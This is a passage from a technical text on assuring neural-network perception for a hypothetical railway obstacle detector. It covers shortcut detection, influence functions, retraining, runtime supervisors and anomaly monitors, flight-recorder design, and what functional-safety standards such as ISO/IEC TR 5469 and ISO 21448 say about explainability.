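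Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a deep network and an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The older classifier's maps for "horse" fell into four groups. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, it used a source tag, a small piece of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the "horse" score, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's answers for horses.

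But the deep network had learned its own shortcut, which was to recognise aeroplanes by the borders of their pictures. It needed square pictures, so a program had filled in the borders of those that weren't, and the filling around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. People had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the problem, but SpRAy exposed it. To make the method practical for larger datasets, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses t-SNE or UMAP to project the coordinates that the clustering step computes for each map onto a plane. The groups that an analyst sees there closely match the clusters.

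SpRAy works best when some images contain the shortcut and others don't. The reproducibility study coloured half of the zeros in a digit dataset red, and the maps separated neatly into those based on colour and those based on shape. In the railway dataset, everyone wears high-visibility clothing, so SpRAy would have no second group for comparison and would probably miss this shortcut. It would have a better chance of finding the platform edge if the developers first cropped the images so that every person was in the same position.

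### Tracing an error to training examples

Once the developers know what a group of failures has in common, they may want to know which training images taught the detector to behave that way. The direct method is to remove one image, retrain, and see whether the error changes, but nobody can train 40,000 detectors. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. The influence of training example z on a test example is

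I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the network's weights. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. If training example z counted slightly more, the weights would move in proportion to −H⁻¹∇L(z). Multiplying this by ∇L(z_test) gives I, the rate at which the test loss changes as z counts more. Removing z from n training examples therefore changes the test loss by about −I/n.

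A model with a single weight θ is enough to check the formula. It predicts θ for every example, and its loss on an example with the value z is (θ − z)²/2. Training on 100 examples with an average of 3 gives θ = 3, and H is 1. For a test value of 4, the loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 3 − 4 = −1. A training example with the value 6 has a gradient of −3. Its influence is −(−1)(−3) = −3, so removing it should raise the test loss by 3/100 = 0.03. Retraining without it lowers θ to 2.970 and raises the loss by 0.031.

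For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid computing it in full by using only its products with vectors. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining a convolutional network with 2,616 weights.

They also deliberately introduced a fault into a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital. The training data covered about 20,000 patients, including 24 children, of whom 3 had returned. They removed 20 of the children who hadn't returned, leaving 4, of whom 3 had. The model then wrongly classified many children in the test set. For one such error, the influence scores of the 4 training children were 30 to 40 times as large as those of any other patient. The model's coefficients did not clearly reveal the cause, since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child.

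TracIn, by Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, needs no Hessian. When training takes a step of size η using example z, the test loss falls by about η∇L(z_test)·∇L(z). In the one-weight model, a step of 0.01 using the example 6 moves θ from 3 to 3.03. The formula predicts a fall of 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, and the actual fall is 0.0296. TracIn adds up these effects over copies of the network saved during training, called checkpoints:

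TracIn(z, z_test) = Σ η_c ∇L(z_test, θ_c) · ∇L(z, θ_c)

where θ_c are the weights at checkpoint c. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that using only some moments of the training makes the estimate less accurate. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) adds that the theory assumes training on one example at a time, which would be far too slow in practice.

### Why influence estimates are fragile

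*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small networks, often wrong for deep ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Their quality also depended on the network's width, the training settings and the choice of test example.

The formula assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neither is true of deep networks. Another problem is that H⁻¹ divides by the curvature, which is close to zero in many directions. If both gradients are 0.01 in a direction with a curvature of 0.0001, that direction contributes 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 1 to the size of the influence. Estimating the curvature as 0.0002 would halve the contribution. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the cause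 of the fragility still unclear. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) attributes it to this kind of instability and proposes reporting a guaranteed range instead of a single number.

Tracing a failure to particular training examples is difficult partly because training is random. It starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, so the same dataset can produce one detector that misses a person and another that finds them. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore study how an example changes the distribution of results across training runs. They also show that influence functions can be justified in these terms without assuming a convex loss.

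A newer method, MAGIC, avoids the approximation by differentiating through the entire training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) checks MAGIC's predictions by retraining with the data in the same order, and finds that their validity depends on the training setup. Even an exact derivative describes only small changes, whereas a repair may replace thousands of images. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting data.

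The railway developers can still use the estimates to decide which training images to look at first. If the highest-ranked images for a missed person include several crouching people without boxes, the missing labels are a likely cause. To test this, the developers could correct those labels, train five detectors with the corrections and five without, and compare how often each group misses similar people. However, influence scores only rank images that are in the dataset. If the detector misses people in dark clothes because the dataset has none, some of the images that are ranked may wrongly seem to explain the failure.

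### Whether people notice the fault

All of these methods end with a person looking at images or maps. Attaoui and colleagues tested this step for SAFE with 19 doctoral students, who looked at images from a cluster and ticked on a list what the images had in common. Of the 19 answers, 17 were right with five images, 16 with ten and 14 with fifteen, perhaps because larger samples included more images that didn't fit. The differences are not statistically significant, but the results suggest that five images are enough.

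The task was easier than real diagnosis, though. The students knew the images shared a cause, and the right answer was on the list. No group looked at unsorted failures, so the study doesn't show how much the clustering helped. In the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, people using attribution maps did barely better than chance, even though they knew the model might be relying on the caption. Neither experiment tested whether people notice a fault that nobody has mentioned, which an engineer looking for unknown shortcuts has to do.

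The practical cases are more encouraging. The source tag had gone unnoticed in a widely used dataset until researchers looked at heat maps. With HUDD, two clusters of head-position failures matched none of the causes the researchers had listed in advance. When they looked at the images, they saw white teeth, which no training image contained. But cases like these are a biased sample, because people rarely publish cases where a method missed a fault. The aeroplane borders are a useful exception, because experts had looked at the right maps and missed the fault. It was found only because a second method sorted the maps for them.

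A development team could measure how well it finds faults by planting one without telling the reviewers and giving explanations to only half of them. If 9 of 12 reviewers with explanations found the fault and only 3 of 12 without them did, the difference would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04). The test should include some detectors without a planted fault, because otherwise reviewers who report a problem in every detector would look very successful.

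### Collecting more data

The usual repair is to add training images of the situation in which the network fails. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the six networks before and after retraining. For the baselines, the researchers chose about the same number of new images at random, and either used all of them or kept only those that the network got wrong. The two papers report slightly different baselines for eyeglasses.

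| Network | Before | Better baseline | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 96.0 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Closed eyes | 88.0 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 96.3 |
| Head position | 44.1 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| Face points | 45.0 | 73.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 |
| Traffic signs | 81.7 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| Eyeglasses | 84.1 | 96.7–97.0 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

SAFE raised accuracy by 0.8 to 34.2 points, but the large gains came mostly from having more data. For head position, adding random images accounts for about 23 of the 25 points. The original training images showed only six simulated faces, and the new ones added two more, so almost any selection would have helped. HUDD's advantage over the better baseline was at most 2.1 points, and SAFE's was at most 5.3.

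Even this advantage may be slightly overstated, because HUDD and SAFE chose new images that resembled failures in the test set, and the researchers then measured accuracy on that same set. The random baselines did not use the test-set failures to choose images. A fairer comparison would find the clusters on one set of images and measure the improvement on another.

Developers can also give existing images of a failure group more weight in retraining, as Zhang and colleagues did for bicycles partly hidden by a person. Ordinary retraining on all bicycle images raised average precision, a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms, from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving more weight to images that matched this description raised it to 33.6, so in this case the diagnosis contributed much more than additional training did.

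### Changing labels, penalties and other repairs

If the labels are wrong, adding images with the same kind of error will make the problem worse. The developers have to correct the existing labels and the instructions that led to the errors. For instance, if annotators have drawn no boxes around people sitting on a platform edge, correcting ten influential images won't help much while several hundred similar ones are still mislabeled.

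When the network relies on a shortcut, developers can add a penalty to the loss. If m marks the pixels that should not matter, such as the platform edge, and y is the "person" score, the new loss is

L + λ Σ mᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then favours weights for which small changes to the edge have little effect. But a small gradient doesn't rule out dependence, because the score may have levelled off.

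This penalty does not reduce the reliance on high-visibility clothing, because the jacket covers the same pixels as the person. The developers could instead recolour the jackets in a copy x′ of each image x and penalise the squared difference in score, (y(x) − y(x′))². If the score is 0.9 for the yellow jacket and 0.3 for the grey one, the penalty is 0.36 before multiplication by λ. The penalty is zero when the colour makes no difference to the score, even if both images get the same low score. The ordinary loss has to prevent such low scores, so the developers need to check the miss rate as well as the difference.

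Some causes require a change outside the network. Attaoui and colleagues suggest adding a second camera to a head-position system that fails when one eye is out of view, and radar to a seat sensor that confuses a bag in a child seat with a child. If the railway detector misses people lying down at 200 metres because they are only 8 pixels tall, a camera with a longer focal length may help more than any amount of retraining.

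### Verifying again

Retraining changes weights throughout the network, so it can introduce failures in situations unrelated to the repair. Suppose the railway detector missed people in 40 of 2,000 test encounters before the repair and in 25 afterwards. If 15 of the 25 were among the original 40, the repair fixed 25 failures and caused 10 new ones. The developers should examine those 10 before accepting the new version, because missing one person lying on the track may matter more than missing several standing beside it.

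The original test images lose much of their value as evidence once they have guided a repair. The developers need new recordings for the final test, including enough of the situation that the repair addressed. If the repair concerned people in dark clothes, all of the 450 encounters without a miss would have to be new and involve such people. The developers also have to repeat the attribution checks, any formal proofs and the tests on the train's computer.

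## Confidence, monitoring and records in operation

D-RISE is too slow to keep up with the repaired detector in service, and nobody on the train could act on a heat map in time. Monitoring relies instead on numbers that a program can compute immediately, such as how unusual an image is or how much several networks disagree. A supervisor is a component that uses these numbers to monitor a network in operation and can reject the network's output or trigger a safe response.

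SAFEXPLAIN published separate software for development and operation. RISE's *EXPLib* contains explanation methods for development. SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released DLLib, which contains the parts of a supervisor, in October 2025. According to CORDIS, the project's methods address three reasons to distrust an output. The input may differ from the training data, as when a network trained only on people receives an image of a dog. The model may be unreliable even on familiar inputs. The image may also contain too little information, for example because two objects overlap.

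### Unusual images

To find unusual inputs, DLLib uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to reproduce its input. One half, the encoder, reduces an image to a short list of numbers, each with a mean μ and a spread σ. The other half, the decoder, rebuilds the image from values drawn at random from these ranges. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + β Σ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

where x is the image, x̂ the reconstruction and β a weight. The sum is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, so it keeps the codes of ordinary images close together. A VAE trained on ordinary railway images should rebuild similar images well and unusual ones badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score.

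Engineers can turn the error into a p-value by comparing it with the errors on ordinary images that the VAE has not trained on. If 4 of 999 such images have an error at least as large as the new image's, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2020) tested a VAE monitor in 100 normal simulations and 100 with an attack that slightly alters the pixels to mislead the network. The p-values of attacked images were almost zero, and the monitor raised very few false alarms. The alarm came within 10 images, or half a second. The railway camera takes 10 images in a second, during which the train travels 17 metres, so a 10-image delay would fit within the 50-metre margin.

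Small unusual objects are harder to detect. A person at 200 metres fills about 430 of the image's 2 million pixels. If the VAE gets each of those pixels wrong by 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the average squared error rises by about 0.00005. An error of only 0.01 across the whole image adds 0.0001, twice as much. The monitor could therefore detect fog or a wet lens but miss an unusual person. Scoring small patches along the track would help, although each extra score could also trigger a false alarm.

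### Activations and outputs

DLLib also looks for unusual activations and outputs. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* describes one way to monitor activations, which is to group similar examples and enclose each group in a box. Suppose a box covers values from 0.2 to 0.8 for one neuron and from 1 to 3 for another. An image with activations of 0.5 and 4.1 is outside the box, so the monitor raises an alarm unless another box contains the image.

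For object detectors, *SAFE: Sensitivity-Aware Features for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (unrelated to the clustering tool of the same name) takes activations for every detected object. It trains a small network to tell clean examples from deliberately disturbed ones, so developers don't need to collect real anomalies. But the method scores only detected objects, so it cannot score a person the detector misses.

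Output monitors can use simple physical rules. A person 200 metres away can't appear 200 pixels tall through the railway camera, and a person can't vanish from open track between two images. Kaakai and Raffi, from Thales and the research institute IRT SystemX, combine checks on the present, near past and near future, and apply them to inputs, internal states and outputs. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) proposes using large general-purpose models to check perception against requirements during operation. This is a research idea, and it would require evidence that the large models are themselves reliable.

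### Confidence from several answers

A detector that gives a score of 0.9 isn't necessarily right 90 percent of the time, so developers often compare several answers. An ensemble runs several networks on the same image. DLLib's SEMDRLIB component generates diverse versions of a model and also transforms the image, for example by shifting it or changing its brightness. The results should have the same meaning without being identical bit for bit. Two versions are enough to detect a disagreement, and a third makes it possible to settle it by vote.

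Comparing the scores of several networks helps to separate an unreliable model from an uninformative image. Suppose four networks all give a partly hidden object a "person" score of 0.5. For another object, two give 0.05 and two give 0.95. Both averages are 0.5, which corresponds to an uncertainty (entropy) of 1 bit. For the first object, each network's score also has an entropy of 1 bit, so none of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. For the second, each score has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, and disagreement accounts for the other 0.71. More training data might resolve the disagreement, but classifying the partly hidden object probably requires a clearer view.

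Agreement between versions is reassuring only if they fail for different reasons. If three versions each miss 5 percent of people independently, a majority vote misses 0.7 percent. But if all three miss the same 4 percent of people because nobody in the training data wore dark clothes, voting cannot bring the miss rate below 4 percent.

### A simpler second model

DLLib's surrogate model uses selected features and is a lightweight alternative to a deep detector. For the railway, it might detect upright shapes that move relative to the rails. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes interpretable components as a possible fallback when monitors report unexpected behaviour. It also mentions using a random forest, a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined, to identify perception errors from information about the environment.

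A surrogate can provide a second output to compare with the detector's, but its rules explain the detector's output only where the two models agree, and even then the detector may have computed it differently. If they agree on 98 percent of images, the surrogate's rules can't explain the detector's output on the other 2 percent, and an accident investigator is quite likely to need an explanation for one of those images.

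### Accepting, rejecting or slowing down

A decision rule turns the scores into an action. In SAFEXPLAIN's Core Demo, a small demonstration of the whole architecture, the AI influences the decision but does not determine it alone, as insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) reports. The invented railway system might use these rules:

| Supervisor's result | Action |
|---|---|
| Normal scores and agreement | Use the detector's boxes |
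| One unusual image | Keep any boxes, but don't treat an empty track as clear |
| Three unusual images in a row | Slow to 30 km/h |
| No usable image for half a second | Apply the emergency brake |

When the system rejects an output, it must not treat the track as empty. If the model draws a box around a person in an unusual image, discarding that box could prevent the train from braking. Slowing down helps because at 30 km/h the train needs only about 40 metres to react and stop. A standing person at that distance appears 180 pixels tall, compared with 36 at 200 metres.

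False alarms limit how strict the rule can be. At 10 images a second, the supervisor checks 36,000 images an hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per image would produce 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. If each alarm stopped the train, the railway could not use the system.

Requiring three alarms in a row helps less than it would if alarms were independent, because successive images are nearly identical. With independent alarms, three given images would all produce false alarms once in a billion times, so the train would slow down unnecessarily about once in three years of continuous running. If each false alarm instead has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, the 36 false alarms an hour form about 18 runs. A quarter of these reach three images, so the train slows down unnecessarily about 4.5 times an hour. Developers should measure the rate of unnecessary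 slowdowns on complete journeys, because it can't be calculated from the false alarm rate per image alone.

A monitor can also be too strict to be useful. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a network whose monitor warns on every input is safe but performs badly. The paper considers both the confidence of the monitor's judgement and the probability that it can confidently judge a future input. Developers should likewise report both how many dangerous errors the monitor catches and how often it interrupts normal service.

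### SAFEXPLAIN's demonstrators

The project applied its architecture to three cases. The railway function detects and locates people and objects that block the line or the doors, according to the AI-on-Demand Platform's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023). Doors need different rules from open track because people are expected near them and a stationary train is already in a safe state.

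The automotive demonstrator runs in CARLA, a driving simulator. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) describes a network that finds lanes and objects, a separate component that monitors perception quality, and fixed rules for braking and collision warnings. Other software checks whether each component runs properly. An assessor can test the braking rules with conventional methods, even though their inputs come from a network.

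In the space demonstrator, a spacecraft estimates the position and orientation of a satellite it is approaching. AIKO ran the system on an NVIDIA Orin AGX, an embedded computer, and deliberately introduced sensor noise, delayed images and changes to the model. The diagnostics detected every anomaly, while a safety control module continuously assessed whether docking was feasible.

This is a useful integration test, but AIKO's account gives neither the number of trials nor the false-alarm rate. If there was one trial of each kind, three successes out of three are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a miss rate of up to 63 percent on similar anomalies, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. The published description of DLLib also gives no detection or false-alarm rates. SAFEXPLAIN (2025) calls the examples supplied with its middleware, the software that connects the components, "toy" examples. The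 demonstrators therefore support the claim that the parts work together but don't establish an integrity level.

Other space projects use similar monitoring. *Addressing Domain Gap in Vision-Based RPO Technologies for Inspection and Life Extension* (Khan, 2026) presents a position-estimation system that outputs quality measures during operation to help detect and recover from faults. The company Infinite Orbits is preparing for a demonstration in low Earth orbit.

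### Attacks and sensor faults

An unusual image may come from a dirty lens or from someone trying to deceive the network. A dirty lens only needs cleaning, whereas an attacker may have compromised the camera connection and could do the same on other trains. CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* lists a 2025 SAFEXPLAIN paper by Lowe, Ulan and colleagues on distinguishing attacks from natural sensor anomalies in object detection, and another from that year by Caro, Brando and Abella on image transformations as a defence against attacks.

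*Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise* (2021) detects attacks with a conditional VAE, which receives both the image and the class that the network predicted. If an attack makes the network classify a person as a post, the VAE rebuilds the image as a post, so the reconstruction error is large. Ordinary noise usually leaves the class unchanged, so the reconstruction still resembles a person. The method depends on the attack changing the class, so it may miss one that only moves a detector's bounding box. Severe noise can also change the class and be mistaken for an attack.

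*PASA* (2024) detects attacks by measuring how sensitive a prediction and its attributions are to changes in the input, so no one has to read the explanations. A method of this kind could run on a train only with a fast explainer. Grad-CAM might finish within a tenth of a second, but RISE would not, because it needs thousands of passes through the model.

ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2025) studies attacks on a network that estimates a spacecraft's relative position at close range, and ways to detect them. Its researchers knew of no earlier work on such attacks against spacecraft guidance, so developers have little experience to draw on. An attacker who knows how the network's supervisor works can also search for changes that deceive both, which tests with standard attacks don't cover.

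### Whether a warning is an explanation

A confidence score of 0.6 is understandable, but neither it nor an anomaly flag is an explanation by itself, because neither shows what influenced the detector's output. If the supervisor also reports that the lower third of the image is blurred, this explains the alarm, but not why the detector drew a particular box.

Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, note that most such detectors are hard to interpret. Their SafetyCage framework therefore flags untrustworthy predictions and also provides ways to explore the errors, which could help engineers diagnose a fault afterwards. During operation, the brake needs only a correct flag, and a clear explanation would not make an incorrect one less dangerous.

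### Assuring the supervisor

A learned supervisor has the same weaknesses as the network it monitors. If the railway developers train their VAE on the 40,000 summer images, it may flag ordinary snow as an anomaly. A learned supervisor therefore needs its own requirements, limits on missed errors and false alarms, and representative test data separate from the data used to set its threshold.

Improving the detector can make the whole system worse. Suppose the detector misses 2 percent of people and the supervisor catches 90 percent of these misses, so 0.2 percent of people go undetected. Retraining reduces the detector's misses to 1 percent, but it mainly removes misses that the supervisor would have caught, and it adds a few that the supervisor does not catch. The supervisor now catches only 70 percent of the detector's misses, so 0.3 percent of people go undetected. Developers therefore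 have to retest the two together after every change to either one.

A second learned supervisor watching the first would need supervision too. It is better to use simple components for the final check, such as a timer that brakes the train when images stop arriving. Engineers can test such components thoroughly, but their protection is limited. A timer can't detect an overlooked person in an image that arrives on time.

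### Records for an investigation

After an incident, investigators have time to run explanation methods that were too slow to use on the train, provided they can reproduce what the detector did. EASA has objectives for monitoring and recording in aviation. A useful record for the railway detector would contain the following.

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Images exactly as the network received them | Run the detector again |
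| Boxes and scores from every version | Check that the new run matches |
| Anomaly scores, thresholds and decisions | Find out why the supervisor did or didn't act |
| Capture, output and braking times | Find delays |
| Speed, position and brake commands | Reconstruct the train's movement |
| Checksums of weights and software, settings and random seeds | Restore the same system |

An uncompressed colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes up about 6.2 megabytes, so one camera recording ten images a second produces 224 gigabytes an hour. The train could keep only the last two minutes of images, about 7.5 gigabytes, and save them permanently after an event. The scores would need perhaps a kilobyte per image, or 36 megabytes an hour, so the train could keep them all. Compressing the images would save space, but it could alter small details that a detection depends on.

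Railway projects already collect both kinds of data. Siemens Mobility's *Perception systems for railways* describes field tests that store raw sensor data together with detections. Europe's Rail's *D36.4* (2026) describes a demonstration of onboard systems whose diagnostics handle periodic and event-triggered data and support automated logging.

The choice of events that trigger saving matters most when the detector misses someone. The supervisor may not raise an alarm either, and a recorder that saves images only after an alarm from one of the two would then overwrite them. The recorder should also save images when a driver brakes in an emergency, an impact sensor is triggered or someone presses a button to report a near miss.

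Investigators should first run the recorded images through the restored detector and compare its boxes with those produced on the train. If they match, D-RISE or a concept test can help explain the miss. If they don't, the investigators have to find out why first, because any saliency map would explain an output that the train never produced.

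## What standards and authorities say about explanation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency already treats operating records as part of explainability, but its guidance doesn't require anyone to keep them. Other texts on explanation vary in how binding they are, and several are still drafts.

Laws are binding, while standards are voluntary until a law, an authority or a contract requires them. For example, a railway that names IEC 61508 in a purchase contract obliges the manufacturer to follow it. Standards bodies also publish weaker documents. A technical specification can contain requirements, but its subject is usually still developing. A publicly available specification meets an urgent need before a full standard is possible. A technical report contains information but no requirements. Authorities publish guidance on what they expect to accept, and proposals that have no force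 until somebody adopts them.

### Technology classes and usage levels

The main document connecting functional safety with AI is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It is a technical report, so developers can't strictly comply with it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). When TR 5469 appeared, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade it.

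TR 5469 gives an example scheme that sorts AI in two ways. One is by usage level, which describes the AI's role. The right-hand column applies it to the invented railway.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Railway example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system and able to decide automatically | The detector, if its boxes trigger the brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system but unable to decide automatically | A network that reports a dirty lens for diagnosis |
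| B1, B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can (B1) or can't (B2) decide automatically | A network that looks for label errors |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | Crowd forecasts that slow the train early, so that it needs the emergency brake less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it | Passenger counting on an isolated computer |

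The technology class describes how far known methods can assure the AI. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. In Class II, they are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. In Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. One product can contain components from different classes. For example, the C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic are in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

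No recognised route allows a Class III network to be used at levels A to C. The railway detector at level A1 therefore has to be in Class II, and its developers have to find the additional methods needed to qualify it for that class. At level D, a network's class doesn't matter because the separation provides the protection. This is also the only level at which the scheme allows a model to keep learning in operation.

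Explanations could contribute to those methods and, in rare cases, move a function into Class I. TR 5469 describes engineers extracting knowledge from a trained model, validating it and programming it as ordinary software. Suppose a small network on the train predicts the stopping distance from the speed and the wetness of the rails. If engineers find that it has learned the formula v²/2a, with a braking rate a of 1 metre per second squared on dry rails and 0.7 on wet ones, they can program the formula and discard the network. At 60 km/h the formula gives 139 metres on dry rails and 198 on wet ones, and anyone can check it. Engineers cannot do the same for "recognise a person", because no exact formula is known.

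TR 5469 lists the degree of explainability as one of the factors highly relevant to a network's class. It contains no rule for how much explanation moves a network from Class III to Class II, so two assessors could classify the same detector differently.

### Explainability and transparency

Clause 8.3 distinguishes explainability from transparency. An AI system is explainable if it can express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. It is transparent if appropriate information about its internal processes is available to the people concerned.

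A system can be transparent without being explainable, or explainable without being transparent. If a supplier gives the assessor all the weights of the railway detector, the detector is transparent, but the assessor can't tell from several million numbers why it gives a particular output. If the supplier keeps the weights secret, the assessor can still use RISE to help explain the outputs, because RISE needs only inputs and outputs. TR 5469 mentions RISE for this situation and notes that it gives insights for certain types of network. TR 5469 also warns that too much transparency can overwhelm people with information or conflict with security and trade secrets.

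The clause then lists four considerations for evaluating a system:

- whether sufficient information about the system is available;
- whether the intended recipient can understand it, who might be a developer, a first responder or a bystander;
- whether it delivers correct, complete and reproducible results consistently;
- whether it is adequate for the required confidence.

The third is the hardest to satisfy. Tests such as randomising a network's weights can expose an incorrect explainer, but no test in common use can establish that an explanation is correct. An attribution map is also always incomplete because it does not show why a region mattered. Reproducibility is easier to achieve because developers can store the random seeds. According to the clause itself, a system may give an account of its decision that is clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete.

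The fourth consideration leaves the decision to the developer and the assessor, because the clause doesn't define "adequate". The clause recommends a methodical, formally documented evaluation of interpretability even where full explanation is impossible. Such an evaluation helps developers compare models and, if the inputs were recorded, helps investigators after an accident.

Clause 8.3 also describes a trade-off in which high explainability sometimes comes with lower performance. This is a reason to be careful with any general demand for explainable models. If a simple model misses twice as many people as a deep network, understanding how it reaches its outputs doesn't make up for the additional accidents.

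### From a property to a limit

For AI that existing standards can't cover, TR 5469 suggests deriving acceptance criteria in steps. Developers divide the system into data acquisition, learning and the processing of new inputs. For each stage they name desirable properties, break these into topics, choose methods for each topic, and set acceptance criteria for the results. The criteria must fit an overall argument based on a principle that doesn't depend on the technology. One such principle is ALARP, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Another is GAMAB, from French railways, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one.

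Most explanation results fit poorly into such an argument. Engineers can derive a limit on the share of people missed from the safety function's risk reduction factor, and a factor of 150 allows about 0.7 percent. They can't derive a limit on attribution in this way. A detector with 5 percent of its attribution on the platform edge could miss more people than one with 15 percent, so a rule that allows at most 10 percent could accept the worse detector and reject the better one.

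Testing the detector's behaviour can connect an attribution map to a safety requirement. Suppose the detector misses 0.5 percent of people on platforms, but 3 percent when the developers paint over the platform edge in the images. If the painted images are a fair substitute for open track, and a fifth of encounters happen on open track, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3, or 1 percent, which is above the 0.7 percent allowed. The attribution map led the developers to the problem, but an assessor needs the miss rate to check the requirement.

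### Why the middle layers are not enough

Clause 9.6 of TR 5469, a short note on explainable AI, suggests that sufficiently explainable AI could let developers assure learned functions much as they assure conventional ones. It says that requiring sufficient explanation for every Class II system is currently impractical. It also says that more modest techniques, such as heat maps of the internal nodes that contributed to a decision, may help with verification and audits. Developers who use these techniques have to consider whether the meaning they extract is consistent with the safety requirements.

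According to the note, understanding gained from the middle layers of a deep network does not by itself justify the claim that the network behaves safely, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate that claim.

The earlier test with partly hidden people shows why. The limb classifier, applied to a late layer, found a limb in 330 of 400 images (82.5 percent). The detector drew a box in only 310 images (77.5 percent), and it drew none in 30 of the images where the classifier had found a limb. An assessor who looked only at the limb scores would overestimate the detector, because the layers after the one tested sometimes fail to use the limb information.

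Some concept methods partly avoid this objection. A TCAV score uses the gradient from one layer through all later layers to the output, so it measures whether the output is sensitive to the concept. But it describes only one direction in that layer, and other information can reach the output along other directions. Developers can also blur the limb in the image and measure how much the output score changes. This test involves every layer, but its result holds only for the images tested.

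Despite the objection, middle-layer explanations can help developers find faults. In 60 of the 400 images, the classifier found no limb and the detector missed the person, so the developers have a good idea where to look. But they can't use the 330 images with a recognised limb as proof that the detector will behave safely.

### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, that would set requirements on the subject. Its first part entered the work programme on 6 May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The third part, which gives examples of application, reached the committee draft stage, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

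According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 is planned to cover AI within a safety-related function, conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI, and AI used to design or verify safety functions. The last group could include learned tools that developers use to test a detector. Part 1 is meant to be used with the applicable functional safety standards, so it would supplement IEC 61508.

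A manufacturer who cites TS 22440 in a safety case is citing a text that may change until its parts are final. TR 5469 remains the published document, but it sets no requirements, so an assessor can't reject a detector for failing to meet it.

### Road vehicles

Cars have two established safety standards. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a broken memory chip or a programming error. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken. For example, a camera and network may work as designed and still miss a cyclist partly hidden by a post. Missed detections like this are the typical failure of a trained network, which is why TR 5469 lists ISO 21448 among the few international standards with content on AI.

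Annex D of ISO 21448 covers the implications for machine learning. Analysing a network's interpretability can help engineers find the conditions that trigger a failure, for example by grouping the cyclists the network missed and looking at what their images have in common. But the annex is informative, so a manufacturer can conform to the standard without following the annex.

In December 2024, ISO added a publicly available specification specifically on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Its scope runs from safety requirements and data quality through architecture and tools to verification and validation, and includes the evidence needed to support an assurance argument for the safety of the whole system. The draft's table of contents, published by ISO, has a clause on applying ISO 26262 to the development of AI systems, so manufacturers keep their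 existing processes and extend them.

In this framework, an explanation such as a heat map can serve as one piece of evidence among several, but the manufacturer has to show what claim it supports. For a car's pedestrian detector, the claim might be that the detector doesn't need a pavement in the image to find a person.

### EASA's nine objectives

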